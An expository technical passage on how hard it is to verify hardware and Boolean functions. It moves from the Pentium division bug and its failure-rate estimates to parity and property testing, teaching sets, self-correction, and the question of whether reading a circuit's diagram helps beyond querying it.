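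The fault also depends on the divisor, because a division can reach a bad cell only if the divisor begins with one of five patterns (1.0001, 1.0100, 1.0111, 1.1010 or 1.1101) and its next six bits are all 1. Coe and Tang proved this, and Edelman gives a new proof. Pratt describes the same divisors as five intervals, each of width 2^−10, just below 18/16, 21/16, 24/16, 27/16 and 30/16. Together, the intervals contain 5/1,024 of all divisors, or about one in 205.

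Without the scaling, the divisors at risk lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 times a power of two. Nicely's divisor, 824,633,702,441, is 18,391 less than 3 × 2^38. The best-known failing example came from Tim Coe, an engineer who designed floating-point hardware. When dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, the Pentium gives 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. That divisor is 3 × 2^20 − 1, which in binary is 10 followed by twenty 1s.

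Even an at-risk divisor usually gives the right quotient. These divisors account for all the failures and make up one in 205 of all divisors, so random divisions by them fail about once in 43 million. A tester who knew the five intervals would need about 130 million tests instead of 26 billion.

The theorem also made a software repair possible. Intel's recommended repair, as Nicely describes it, checks each divisor for the dangerous pattern before dividing. If the pattern is present, the program multiplies both operands by 15/16, which removes the pattern from the divisor and leaves the quotient unchanged. The programmer does not need to know which dividends would fail, because every failure involves a divisor with the pattern.

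### Random bit patterns and everyday numbers

Intel calculated its rate by assuming that every bit pattern is equally likely, but the numbers people divide are rarely random. IBM Research (1994) pointed out that ordinary decimal arithmetic often produces divisors at risk of triggering the fault. For example, a computer's result for 4.1 − 1.1 is slightly less than 3 because of rounding. Rounding also set off the Excel fault.

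The failure rate therefore depends heavily on where the numbers come from. In one experiment, Pratt started with only the number 1 and repeatedly combined earlier results by random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. He found 12 faulty divisions in about 50 million. Some of the wrong results entered later calculations, and one burst produced about 1,700 further errors without any new division faults. In another experiment, he subtracted a millionth from whole numbers up to 100 and divided one result by another.

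| How the tester chooses the divisions | Failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit patterns (Intel) | 1 in 8.77 billion | 26 billion |
| Simulated spreadsheet arithmetic (IBM Research) | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Random divisors from the five intervals | 1 in 43 million | 130 million |
| Random calculations starting from 1 (Pratt) | 1 in 4 million | 12 million |
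| Divisors at risk with about twenty 1s after the opening pattern (IBM Research) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Small whole numbers minus a millionth (Pratt) | 1 in 400 | 1,200 |

The last column is calculated as if the tests were independent, which is only roughly true for the spreadsheets and for Pratt's chained calculations. Even so, finding the same fault takes 26 billion tests with one way of choosing inputs and 1,200 with another.

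Intel assumed that a user performs 1,000 divisions a day and estimated one error every 27,000 years. IBM Research assumed 4.2 million divisions a day and estimated one error every 24 days. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000. Different input distributions account for a factor of only about 90, and the rest comes from the assumed number of divisions per day.

*Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) notes that IBM had a commercial interest because it made a competing processor. Intel had an interest too. Nicely thought Intel's estimate was closer to the truth, mainly because roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without anyone noticing an error. That is decent evidence that the fault seldom caused visible trouble, but weaker evidence that errors seldom occurred, since a wrong digit in a spreadsheet looks like any other digit. Nicely noticed his error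 because he had a second answer to compare with the first.

Like the Excel fault, this one arose without an adversary, and again a single case is little evidence of how common such faults are. Shirriff mentions that Intel's 1995 list of known Pentium problems contained 21 errata, but we can't tell from that number how rarely the others appeared. There is also a selection effect. People know about the Pentium fault because its failures were frequent enough for somebody to run into one. A fault that affects one division in 10^19 could sit in a widely used chip for years without anyone finding it, so a list of famous faults will always make rare faults look easier to find than they are.

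### Choosing tests with knowledge of the design

Someone who knows how the divider works can do better than random testing without knowing where the fault is. Edelman describes a test program by the numerical analyst William Kahan that picks operands on and near the boundaries between the table's regions, and the bad cells lie along such a boundary.

Knowledge of the design can also mislead testers. Engineers often try to exercise every part of a system at least once. Pratt observes that this method fails when they wrongly believe that some part can never be used, because they write no test for it. If Intel's engineers believed that the processor could never reach the five cells, a test plan based on the design would have skipped them. Pratt considers random tests more likely to succeed in this situation because they do not depend on such beliefs.

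After the fault became public, testers could test for it directly. Nicely ran billions of divisions and reciprocals with the dangerous bit patterns on his replacement chips and saw no errors. If the old fault had remained, at a rate of one in 43 million, even one billion random divisions of this kind would have had only about a 10^−10 chance of missing it. This is excellent evidence that Intel had fixed the old fault, but much weaker evidence about faults with other patterns.

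Failed tests were far more informative than passed ones. According to Shirriff, Coe had no access to the design but worked out the division method from 23 reciprocals that the chip had calculated incorrectly, which another user had collected. Most of them fitted a formula with a repeated factor of four, which suggested that the divider works in base 4. The extreme rarity of the errors suggested that the processor stores each remainder as two numbers and adds them only when necessary. Coe then wrote a simulation that reproduced the chip's errors and identified the bad cells.

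Pratt compared the fault to a particle accelerator, because the scattered errors revealed the chip's internal workings. A Pentium without the fault would have revealed almost none of this, since different tables can produce the same correct quotients. Pratt could not tell even from these errors whether the table distinguished 16 groups of divisors or only six.

### What the chip itself showed

Intel attributed the missing entries to a copying error. Janeba's *The Pentium Problem* quotes Intel's statement that a script for loading the table into the hardware had left out a few entries. *Core Technologies* (*BYTE* magazine, 1995) adds that 1,066 of the 2,048 cells were supposed to hold values and that nobody compared the finished table with the original.

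Shirriff checked this account against the chip itself thirty years later. The Pentium stores the table as a grid of transistors that computes a set of AND terms and joins them with ORs, so the table is physically a small Boolean circuit. He read the transistor pattern under a microscope, worked out the content of every cell, and found 16 missing entries instead of five. The other 11 have no effect on any division, so no black-box test could have revealed them.

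The gaps in the table follow a line. The processor cuts off the low bits of two numbers before looking up the remainder, so the lookup can land one cell too low. A designer has to allow for this by lowering some of the table's boundaries by 1/8, but not the top one. In the faulty chip, the top boundary is exactly 1/8 too low. Shirriff concludes that the program that generated the table contained a mathematical mistake, and he suspects that Intel's statement was technically true but misleading. Pratt had raised the same possibility in 1995 from the wrong quotients alone. The pattern is strong evidence against a random copying error, but it cannot show who made the mistake or why nobody caught it.

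Janeba also mentions a rival story that someone had "proved" the entries would never be used. Shirriff discusses a version from Robert Colwell, the architect of a later Intel processor, in which engineers shrank a table inherited from the 486 and relied on a faulty proof that the change was safe. Shirriff rejects this because the 486 had no such table and the Pentium's grid had unused rows, so there was no shortage of space. His inspection is weaker evidence about whether some other mistaken proof played a part.

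Intel filled all the unused cells with 2, which was simpler than adding just the missing entries and removed the jagged boundary. The new table needs 74 rows of transistors, down from 112.

### From tests to proofs

The table has only 2,048 cells, so a tester with direct access to it could check every one, but would need to know what to compare them with. If a script had dropped some entries, comparing the table with the engineers' own file would have found them. If the file was already wrong, as Shirriff believes, the table would have matched it, and the tester would have needed a standard that didn't come from the same program as the file.

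A checker can verify the division method mathematically by examining each cell of its lookup table. For each cell, the checker works out which divisors and which remainders within the allowed limits might land there, then confirms that the stored digit keeps the next remainder within its limits. If every cell passes, a remainder that starts a step within its limits also ends it within them. The first remainder is always within its limits, since it is less than 2 and the limit is at least 8/3. By induction, so are all the others, and the method gives the right quotient for every pair of operands. This takes about two thousand checks, whereas testing every pair would take some 10^31 divisions.

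Such a proof covers the method and the table, but the adders and the wiring need separate proofs. Edelman reports that Randal Bryant, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a checker of this kind in 1995. It uses binary decision diagrams, graphs that represent a Boolean function compactly by storing repeated parts of its truth table only once. Edelman doubted whether the checker could be applied directly to the Pentium. He also warned that a checker needs correct information about which cells are unreachable, or it may reject a correct table because of an entry that no division uses.

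Pratt thought that a proof checked by hand could be worse than none, because it makes engineers less inclined to pay for one that a computer checks. After the recall, Intel adopted formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification. Such a check would have caught the fault in the Pentium's table under either explanation, as long as the software took the entries from the final chip layout and the limits from the mathematics.

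## Parities and other classes that few tests settle

A proof about the Pentium's divider can cover every division because each step follows the same rule. A black-box tester cannot read the rule, but may know in advance that the system follows some rule of a certain kind. Such a class assumption can link the answers on tested inputs to those on all other inputs. Knowing only that a circuit has at most 10,000 gates does not provide this link, but some other assumptions do. For example, if the system is known to compute a parity of some of its 64 input bits, 64 queries determine all 1.8 × 10^19 rows of its truth table.

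### Parities

A parity picks out some of the n input bits and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. It is the XOR of the chosen bits, where XOR (written ⊕) is addition without carrying, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Each set of input bits gives one parity, so there are 2^n parities, including the one for the empty set, which always outputs 0.

Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Their XOR is 1 where they disagree, and it equals the parity of the bits that appear in only one of them, because shared bits cancel. Since the parities differ, there is at least one such bit. Flipping that bit flips the XOR, so if we pair up the inputs that differ only in that bit, the two parities disagree on exactly one input in each pair.

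Wu and colleagues offer parities as an exception to their negative result. If the correct function is a parity and the system computes some parity, the system fails on either none of the 2^n inputs or exactly half of them. A wrong system therefore passes k random tests with probability 2^(−k). Passing five tests gives about 97% confidence that the system is correct, and a wrong system has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20.

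The tester can also find out which parity the system computes by querying the n inputs that contain a single 1. The answer is 1 exactly when that position belongs to the chosen set. No method can always identify the parity with fewer than n queries, since n − 1 yes-or-no answers distinguish at most 2^(n−1) of the 2^n candidates. Even checking for one particular parity with certainty takes n queries, because each query gives one linear equation about the set, and fewer than n equations always leave a second solution.

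There are 2^64 parities on 64 bits and as many point functions, and both have small circuits (at most 252 gates for a parity, four for each XOR). But a query with a single 1 splits the remaining parities into two equal halves, and no query does this for point functions. The difficulty of testing a class therefore depends on how its members differ from one another, which can't be determined from their number or circuit size.

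### Polynomials of low degree

Parities belong to a larger family of functions described using two-element arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, addition is XOR, and multiplication is AND. NOT x becomes 1 + x, and x OR y becomes x + y + xy. Since x times x is x, no variable needs a power above 1.

We can write every Boolean function as a polynomial in this arithmetic by translating its circuit gate by gate. The polynomial is unique because there are 2^n possible terms, hence 2^(2^n) polynomials, which is also the number of functions. For example, the three-bit majority function is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables in any of its terms, so majority has degree 2 and a nonempty parity has degree 1.

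A polynomial of degree d that is not identically zero outputs 1 on at least a fraction 2^(−d) of all inputs. To see why, consider a term with d variables. However the other n − d variables are fixed, this term remains, because only a term with more variables could reduce to it and cancel it, and there are none. The resulting polynomial in d variables is therefore nonzero and outputs 1 on at least one of their 2^d settings. Since this holds for every way of fixing the other variables, the fraction over all inputs is at least 2^(−d).

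If the system and its specification both have degree at most d, so does the failure function f, because f is their sum. The consequences depend heavily on d:

- With d = 1, a wrong system fails on at least half of all inputs, as with parities.
- With d = 10, it fails on at least one input in 1,024, and about 3,070 random tests give 95% confidence that it never fails.
- With d = n, the bound is 2^(−n), which is a single input, and the assumption gives no help at all.

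Point functions have degree d = n. A point function is a product of n factors, each either xᵢ or 1 + xᵢ, and multiplying them out produces the term with all n variables. For example, the failure function of the majority circuit with the missing gate is x₁x₃(1 + x₂), which has degree 3 and outputs 1 on one of the eight inputs.

A function has degree n exactly when it outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs, because the term containing all n variables is 1 on one input and every shorter term is 1 on an even number. The failing intervals that Wu and colleagues use each contain 2M + 1 inputs, an odd number, so they all have degree n, the highest possible.

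The case d = 10 also shows how little the size of a class can matter. On 64 bits there are about 184 billion terms with at most ten variables, so the class contains about 2^(184 billion) functions. Circuits with 10,000 gates compute fewer than 2^306,000. Yet fresh random tests can rule out every failure in the far larger class but not in the smaller one. Class size still matters for a fixed public list, through the finite-class bound. Certainty again requires many tests, one for each possible term, and the 184 billion inputs with at most ten 1s are enough.

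The tester needs a reason other than small circuit size to believe that the degree is low, because a small circuit can compute a function of high degree. The AND of 64 bits, for example, takes 63 gates and has degree 64.

### Teaching sets

A teaching set for a function is a set of inputs on which its outputs distinguish it from every other function in its class. A tester who knows the class and the correct function needs a teaching set to be certain, because otherwise some other member of the class passes every test. Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor call the size of a function's smallest teaching set its specification number. Goldman and Kearns call the largest specification number in a class its teaching dimension.

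The class that contains all point functions and the function that always outputs 0 has teaching dimension 2^n, even though all members but one have a teaching set of size 1. A point function can be identified from one example, the input on which it outputs 1. Identifying the zero function takes all 2^n inputs, since any input left out could be the one on which the function outputs 1.

If we remove the zero function from the class, the teaching dimension falls to 1. But Angluin's result still applies, and a learner may need 2^n − 1 queries to find the point. The numbers differ because a teaching set only has to confirm a function that is already known, and finding the function can take far more queries. The gap is smaller for circuits that compare their input with an unknown threshold, where two neighbouring inputs confirm the threshold but finding it takes 64 queries.

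A tester who knows a circuit's class may also know which input to try. Monotone read-once formulas, for example, are built from AND and OR, and each variable appears at most once, as in (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃. The AND of all 64 bits is one of them, and it outputs 1 on a single input, which random tests would almost never find. But a tester can check whether a formula in this class ever outputs 1 by trying the input with all 64 bits on. Without NOT gates, turning an input bit on can never turn the output off, so a formula that outputs 1 on any input also outputs 1 on that one.

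From there, a learner can switch bits off one at a time and undo each change that makes the output 0. After n queries, this leaves a minimal set of 1s that keeps the output at 1. Angluin, Hellerstein and Karpinski built on steps like these to identify any monotone read-once formula with O(n²) queries. A quadratic bound is plausible because the formula is determined by whether the paths from each pair of its variables meet at an AND or an OR. A formula with n variables has n(n−1)/2 such pairs, or 2,016 when n is 64.

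Allowing NOT gates removes the advantage because the class then contains every point function. For any 64-bit input, an AND of all 64 variables, negating those that are 0 in the input, uses each variable once and outputs 1 only on that input.

A single threshold gate is just as bad. To build the point function for an input a, set the weight wᵢ of each input bit to +1 where aᵢ = 1 and to −1 where aᵢ = 0, and let the threshold θ be the number of 1s in a. For a = 101 the gate outputs 1 when

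x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2,

which happens only on 101. Any other input either loses a +1 or picks up a −1. With all weights 0 and θ = 1, the gate never outputs 1. Confirming by queries that a threshold gate computes the zero function therefore takes all 2^n inputs, although anyone who can read the weights need only add up the positive ones and compare the sum with θ.

Other functions in the same class are easy to confirm. For example, 65 tests are enough to check that a threshold gate computes the AND of 64 bits: the input with all bits on and the 64 inputs with exactly one bit off. If the gate answers all of these correctly, every weight must be positive, so switching off more bits lowers the sum further below the threshold. The number of tests needed can therefore depend as much on which function is correct as on the class.

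The table compares the classes on 64 bits.

| Class | Smallest difference between two members | Largest teaching set | Queries to identify an unknown member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | half of all inputs | 64 | 64 |
| Polynomials of degree at most 10 | one input in 1,024 | 184 billion | 184 billion |
| Comparisons with a threshold | one input | 2 | 64 |
| Monotone read-once formulas | one input | at most on the order of 4,096 | on the order of 4,096 |
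| Single threshold gates | one input | 2^64 | 2^64 |

### Certificates

A teaching set is a special case of a certificate. For a known function F, a certificate for a string of bits is a set of its bits whose values force the value of F, whatever the remaining bits are. The certificate complexity of F is the number of bits needed to certify the hardest string.

Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026), in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*, illustrate this with a function called Tribes, which divides the string into blocks and outputs 1 when every block contains at least one 1. With 1,000 blocks of ten bits, the ten bits of an all-zero block are enough to certify the value 0, while certifying the value 1 takes 1,000 bits, a 1 from each block. Somebody who doesn't know where to look may have to read all 10,000 bits.

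A truth table is a string of bits, and a global claim is a function of that string. For the claim "no input fails", one failing row certifies a violation, but only the complete table certifies that the claim holds. For "at most M inputs fail", refuting the claim takes M + 1 failing rows, and confirming it takes 2^n − M correct rows. Assuming that the system's function belongs to a known class shrinks these certificates, because it rules out some tables. If the claim is that the system computes one particular function, a certificate within the class is called a teaching set.

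Kayal and colleagues also recast certification as a task like testing against a specification. The tester knows a reference string z and can query another string x. It must accept if x = z and reject if F(x) differs from F(z). They prove that the number of queries a deterministic tester needs equals the certificate complexity, and that random choices do not help a tester that may never give a wrong verdict. Adaptive queries do not help either, as in the counting theorem.

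Tolerating a small chance of error can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. A certificate for a parity on 64 bits takes 64 rows, but two random tests catch a wrong parity with probability 3/4. For the zero function among point functions, the same tolerance reduces the number of tests by almost nothing.

### Testing whether the system is a parity

So far, the tester has assumed that the function belongs to the class. Checking exactly whether a function is a parity takes on the order of 2^n queries, because the check must distinguish the zero function, which is a parity, from point functions on two or more bits, which are not.

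Property testing has a weaker requirement. The tester must accept each function in the class with probability at least 2/3, and must reject with the same probability each function that is ε-far from the class, meaning one that differs from every member on at least a fraction ε of inputs. It may accept or reject any other function. Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold*, trace the subject to work by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld and by Rubinfeld and Sudan.

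The linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld checks for parities with three queries. The tester draws two inputs x and y at random, XORs them bit by bit to get a third, and checks whether

f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y).

A parity always passes. A function at distance δ from the nearest parity fails with probability at least δ. One proof measures, for each parity S, the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with S minus the fraction on which it disagrees. Call this number a(S). The squares of all the a(S) add up to 1, and the probability that f passes works out to

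1/2 + 1/2 × (the sum of a(S)³ over all S).

The sum of the cubes is at most the largest a(S) times the sum of the squares, so it is at most the largest a(S), which is 1 − 2δ. The function therefore passes with probability at most 1 − δ.

The function f = x₁ AND x₂ differs from the zero function on a quarter of all inputs, and no parity is closer. Its four nonzero a(S) values are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, whose cubes add up to 1/4. So f passes the test with probability 5/8 and fails with probability 3/8, which is higher than the guaranteed 1/4.

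With ε = 0.01, 300 rounds (900 queries) give a 95% chance of rejecting any function that is ε-far from every parity, regardless of the number of input bits. The test needs no source of correct answers, because it only compares the system's answers with each other.

But passing shows only that the function is close to a parity. If one row of a 64-bit parity's truth table is changed, the function is no longer a parity, but it will almost certainly pass because the probability that the 900 queries include that row is below one in 10^16. If the tester already has a specification that is a parity, the linearity test adds little, since 300 random tests against the specification without a failure bound the failure rate by the same 1%.

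### Testers for small circuits and formulas

Many other classes can also be tested with a number of queries that does not depend on n, though it may depend on ε and on the size limit. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (2026) lists single threshold gates, decision lists (chains of "if this bit has this value, output that") and several kinds of small formulas and circuits.

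Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Testing for Concise Representations*, gave a general method for such classes. It uses a number of queries polynomial in s/ε for circuits, formulas and decision trees of size at most s. A formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate, and a decision tree chooses the next bit to read according to the bits already read.

The key is that small circuits depend, at least approximately, on few of their input bits. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* works this out for functions that depend on at most k bits, known as k-juntas. The tester proceeds roughly as follows:

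1. Divide the n bits at random into about k² blocks, so that the bits that matter probably fall into different blocks.
2. Find the blocks that matter. Whenever two inputs give different outputs, a binary search over the blocks where they differ finds one responsible for the change. If more than k blocks matter, reject.
3. Give all the bits within each block the same value. This produces a function F of at most k variables, which the tester can query.
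4. Check on random inputs that F agrees with the original system, and that F is close to some member of the class.

For the last check, the tester can compare F with every candidate in the class on the same set of random inputs. A modest number of inputs is enough by the finite-class bound, but the computing time is exponential because there are exponentially many candidates.

Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* lowers the query count from s²/ε² to s²/ε for circuits, and from s/ε² to s/ε for formulas. With s = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, that is on the order of 10^11 queries for circuits and 10^7 for formulas. Testing the class therefore takes far more queries than testing against a specification, which needs about 3,000 random tests to bound the failure rate at 0.001.

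Bshouty and Haddad further reduce the number of queries when ε is small. For k-juntas, they lower it from about k/ε to k2^k + 1/ε, again up to constants. With k = 10 and ε one in a million, this is about one million queries instead of ten million. Every tester needs at least on the order of 1/ε queries, because a function that differs from a member of the class on only a fraction ε of inputs can't be distinguished from that member until a query hits one of those inputs. They also show that for circuits of size s, the number of queries stops depending on s once ε is small enough and grows only as 1/ε.

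Most of the saving comes from using XOR to combine a few random inputs into many. In step 4 the tester must find the values of the relevant bits in each random input without knowing where those bits are, which takes extra queries. If u = v ⊕ w, each relevant bit of u is the XOR of the corresponding bits of v and w. So the tester extracts these values for only about log₂(1/ε) random inputs and then uses all their XOR combinations. Twenty inputs give more than a million combinations. The combinations are only pairwise independent, but that is enough for the proof.

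Reducing the computing time can weaken the conclusion. *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021) describes a polynomial-time tester for decision trees of size s. It accepts trees of size s but is guaranteed to reject only functions that are far from every tree of size (s/ε)^(O(log(s/ε))). For s = 100 and ε = 0.01, taking the hidden constant as 1 and the logarithm to base 2, this larger size exceeds 10^53. Every function on 64 bits has a decision tree with at most 2^64 leaves, so with these numbers the tester need not reject any 64-bit function. The guarantee can apply only with many more input bits.

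How much a tester gains from a successful class test depends on the class. Even a tester who was certain that a system is a small circuit could not rule out that it fails on a single input. The same is true for a threshold gate that should never output 1. If the tester were certain that the system is a parity, a few tests would determine its output on every input, but the available class test cannot provide that certainty.

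### When the input distribution is unknown

These testers measure distance as a fraction of all inputs. As with the Pentium, the inputs people use can look very different from random bit patterns. Glasner and Servedio (2007), in *Distribution-Free Testing Lower Bounds for Basic Boolean Functions*, study a tester that does not know the input distribution but can draw samples from it and query any input. In this setting, a function is ε-far from a class if it differs from every function in the class with probability at least ε on an input drawn from that distribution.

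Some simple classes are harder to test when the input distribution is arbitrary and unknown. Glasner and Servedio prove that the number of samples and queries must then grow at least like (n/log n)^(1/5) for ANDs of selected bits, decision lists and single threshold gates. Under the uniform distribution, the number needed for each of these classes does not depend on n.

The proof for ANDs uses triples of inputs a, b and c, where c is the bitwise AND of a and b. If a function is an AND of selected bits, its output on c must be the AND of its outputs on a and b. In the hard case, the function outputs 1 on a and b but 0 on c in each of m triples, and the samples come only from these 3m inputs. By the birthday paradox, a tester needs on the order of √m samples before two are likely to come from the same triple.

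Queries on other inputs help little, because the function also includes an AND over a large set of bits that the tester doesn't know. If a query sets to 0 a bit that was 1 in every sample so far, that bit almost certainly belongs to this set, so the function returns 0 whether or not it is a genuine AND. With m of order (n/log n)^(2/5), the square root gives a bound of order (n/log n)^(1/5).

The bound is weak in practice, since with the proof's constant of 1/20 it comes to less than one query for a million input bits. But it shows that no tester for these classes can have a query count independent of n. The gap between unknown and uniform distributions is much larger for monotone functions, in which turning a bit on never turns the output off. Glasner and Servedio cite an earlier proof that testers for monotone functions need 2^(Ω(n)) queries under an unknown distribution, compared with a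 number polynomial in n and 1/ε under the uniform one. Parities, juntas and low-degree polynomials can be tested with few queries in both settings.

### Estimating degree and sparsity for transformers

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use property tests for a different purpose. Under certain assumptions about training, they bound a transformer's error on new inputs by a quantity that grows with the complexity of the function it learns. They measure complexity by writing the function as a sum of parities with real-number weights. The sparsity is the number of parities in the sum, and the Fourier degree is the largest number of bits in any of them. Fourier degree differs from degree in two-element arithmetic, where the parity of 50 bits has degree 1 rather than 50.

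Computing a function's degree or sparsity exactly takes about T × 2^T steps for T input bits, or about 5.6 × 10^16 steps for T = 50. Lintilhac and Shaikh instead raised the supposed degree or sparsity step by step until a property test accepted it. They tried this on eight random 50-bit functions for each combination of degree (1 to 5) and sparsity (1, 7, 14 or 20). The tests usually accepted at or slightly below the true value. When ε was too large, the estimates were clearly too low. With ε = 0.001, the degree test recovered the right value for most functions.

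The estimates are low because such tests check only whether a function is close to one of low degree. If the degree-5 part of a function has little weight, the function is close to one of degree 4, and a tester may accept it as having degree 4. Underestimating the degree is unsafe because it makes the bound on the transformer's error too optimistic.

The experiment used generated functions of known degree and sparsity, so it does not show the degree or sparsity of any trained transformer. The degree test comes from work on degree in arithmetic modulo 2. Lintilhac and Shaikh state that its proof carries over to their setting, but the two notions of degree differ so much on parities that the claim is worth checking independently.

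### Correcting the answers

Closeness to a parity leaves open which inputs fail. For parities, however, a user can get the right answer on every input without finding the failures. Suppose the box computes a function f that differs from a parity g on a fraction δ of inputs. To find g(x), a wrapper program draws a random input r and returns

f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r).

If the box answers both queries correctly, the wrapper returns g(x ⊕ r) ⊕ g(r) = g(x). Each query on its own is uniformly random whatever x is, so each hits a failing input with probability δ. The wrapper is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2δ on every input, including those where the box always fails.

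For example, let g be the parity of three bits, and let the box be wrong only on 101, where it returns 1 instead of 0. For x = 101, the wrapper is wrong when r is 000 or 101, because exactly one of its two queries is then 101, and it is right for the other six values of r. Every other nonzero x also has exactly two values of r that give a wrong result. For x = 000, the two queries are the same and their answers cancel, so the result is always 0, which is correct. The wrapper is therefore right at least three times out of four on every input, including 101, where the box is always wrong.

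Repeating the procedure with fresh random r and taking the majority makes errors rare. If δ = 0.01, eleven repetitions, or 22 queries, bring the chance of a wrong answer below one in 30 million for any chosen x. If a 64-bit parity has a single altered row, one repetition gives a wrong answer with probability at most 2^(−63).

The wrapper makes the linearity test much more useful. The test alone cannot exclude a failure on the one input that a user cares about, but the wrapper only requires f to be close to a parity, which the test checks. If δ is below 1/4, the wrapper can restore only one parity. Any two different parities differ on half of all inputs, so f cannot be that close to both. The user still has to check that the restored parity is the intended one, and a few comparisons with known correct answers are enough.

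A user could compute a parity directly, so the method becomes valuable when the box computes a harder function. It works for any function g that satisfies g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r), such as multiplication by a fixed secret number modulo m. The box must be a fixed function, because a box that stores earlier queries could detect the pair and change its second answer. The wrapper's code must also be right, but it is short enough to prove correct.

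Because of self-correction, parities can also be tested with few queries under an unknown distribution. The tester first uses uniform queries to check that f is close to some parity, then draws samples from the unknown distribution and compares the box's answer on each with the self-corrected value. If the two differ with probability ε, about 3/ε samples will probably include a difference. Bshouty and Haddad use the same technique inside their testers. A single input bit is itself a parity, so given a function close to that bit, the tester can find the bit's value on any input with a constant number of queries, without knowing its position.

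Polynomials of degree d allow a similar correction but require more queries. The wrapper draws d + 1 random inputs and queries the box at x XORed with each nonempty combination of them, which takes 2^(d+1) − 1 queries. The XOR of the answers is the correct value if the box is right on all of these queries. For d = 10, each correction takes 2,047 queries, and a majority vote over repeated corrections works reliably only if the box is wrong on well under one input in 4,000. For d = 64, the number of queries exceeds the number of rows in the truth table.

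No wrapper of this kind can exist for small circuits in general. The zero function and a point function both have small circuits and differ on one input. If the box returns 1 on that input, it may be computing the zero function with a fault or the point function correctly, and the wrapper cannot determine which answer to return just from the fact that the box is close to the class.

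## Does reading the circuit help?

A tester who can only query a small circuit has to try a large share of all inputs to rule out a single failure. If the tester can also read the circuit diagram, the only obstacle is computing time, and a clever algorithm might use the diagram to find the answer much faster than checking all 2^n rows of the truth table.

For some kinds of circuit, reading the circuit can settle a claim about all inputs faster than testing every input, but nobody knows whether this is true for circuits in general. Williams (2011), in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, points out that whether the claim "no input fails" can always be settled in polynomial time is the P versus NP question.

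### From Rice's theorem to circuits

In 1951, Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, from a program's text, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose that some program G has the property and a program that never stops lacks it. For any program M, we can build a new program that first runs M to the end and then behaves like G. The new program has the property exactly when M stops, so an algorithm that decides the property would also decide whether M stops. Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do this for every M.

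The theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. Hemaspaandra and Rothe (1999) note in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* that it is decidable whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, because one can run it for seven steps.

Every circuit stops and has a finite truth table, so a version of Rice's theorem for circuits has to be about efficiency. Here, a tester is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the number of input bits and the circuit's size, and its verdict is right with probability at least 2/3. Efficient testers can decide some nontrivial properties, so the theorem cannot rule out all of them. Borchert and Stephan gave the example of whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input, which a tester can decide by evaluating the circuit once.

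Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, observed that this counterexample doesn't need the diagram, since one query to the box gives the same answer. They conjectured that any property of the computed function that an efficient tester can decide from the diagram can also be decided efficiently from queries and an upper bound on the circuit's size. They called this a scaled-down Rice's theorem, and later authors call it the Black-Box Hypothesis. The black-box tester is given the size bound so that it may use as much time as a tester that reads the whole diagram.

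A proof of the hypothesis would also prove that P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given circuit outputs 1 on any input, is in NP because an input that makes the circuit output 1 is such a proof. If P equalled NP, a tester with the circuit diagram could therefore solve this problem efficiently. A tester with only the black box still could not, so the hypothesis would be false.

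The reverse does not follow so easily, because the hypothesis concerns every property. Even if P differs from NP, some other property that is hard to decide from queries might be efficiently decidable by reading the circuit. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) describes the original hypothesis as still a major open problem.

### When the tester may assume more

Barak and colleagues came to the hypothesis through obfuscation, which means rewriting a program or circuit so that reading it reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If every circuit could be obfuscated, the hypothesis would follow. They proved that no general method can do this, and the proof also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis.

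That stronger version is a promise problem, meaning that the tester may assume the circuit computes a function from some special family, and its verdict on other circuits doesn't matter. Barak and colleagues build a family in which each function contains two long secret strings, α and β, and has two modes. The first mode outputs β on the input α and zeros on everything else. The second takes the description of a program and reports whether that program outputs β on α. A tester with only the box almost certainly won't guess α, so it gets only zeros from the first mode and "no" from the second. A tester with any circuit for the function can feed the part for the first mode into the second mode and get the answer "yes". This reveals a further hidden bit, which is the property to decide.

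A circuit is too small to take its own description as an input. Barak and colleagues get around this by letting the user evaluate the description one gate at a time on encrypted values. The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers assume these exist, but nobody has proved it.

If one-way functions exist, reading a circuit sometimes reveals what no feasible number of queries can. This does not refute the original hypothesis, which concerns properties defined for every circuit. An efficient algorithm that reads the circuit must also classify circuits outside the family correctly, and recognizing those circuits may be infeasible.

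### Properties that depend on single rows

In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017), Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues ask what would follow if the hypothesis were false. They begin with a lemma, implicit in earlier work by Nisan, about properties that are hard to decide from queries.

Let F be a property of truth tables, and let f be a function with a small circuit. A row of f's truth table is sensitive if changing that row alone changes whether F holds. The sensitivity of F at f is the number k of sensitive rows. Any tester that decides F correctly with probability at least 2/3 for all small circuits needs at least k/2 queries.

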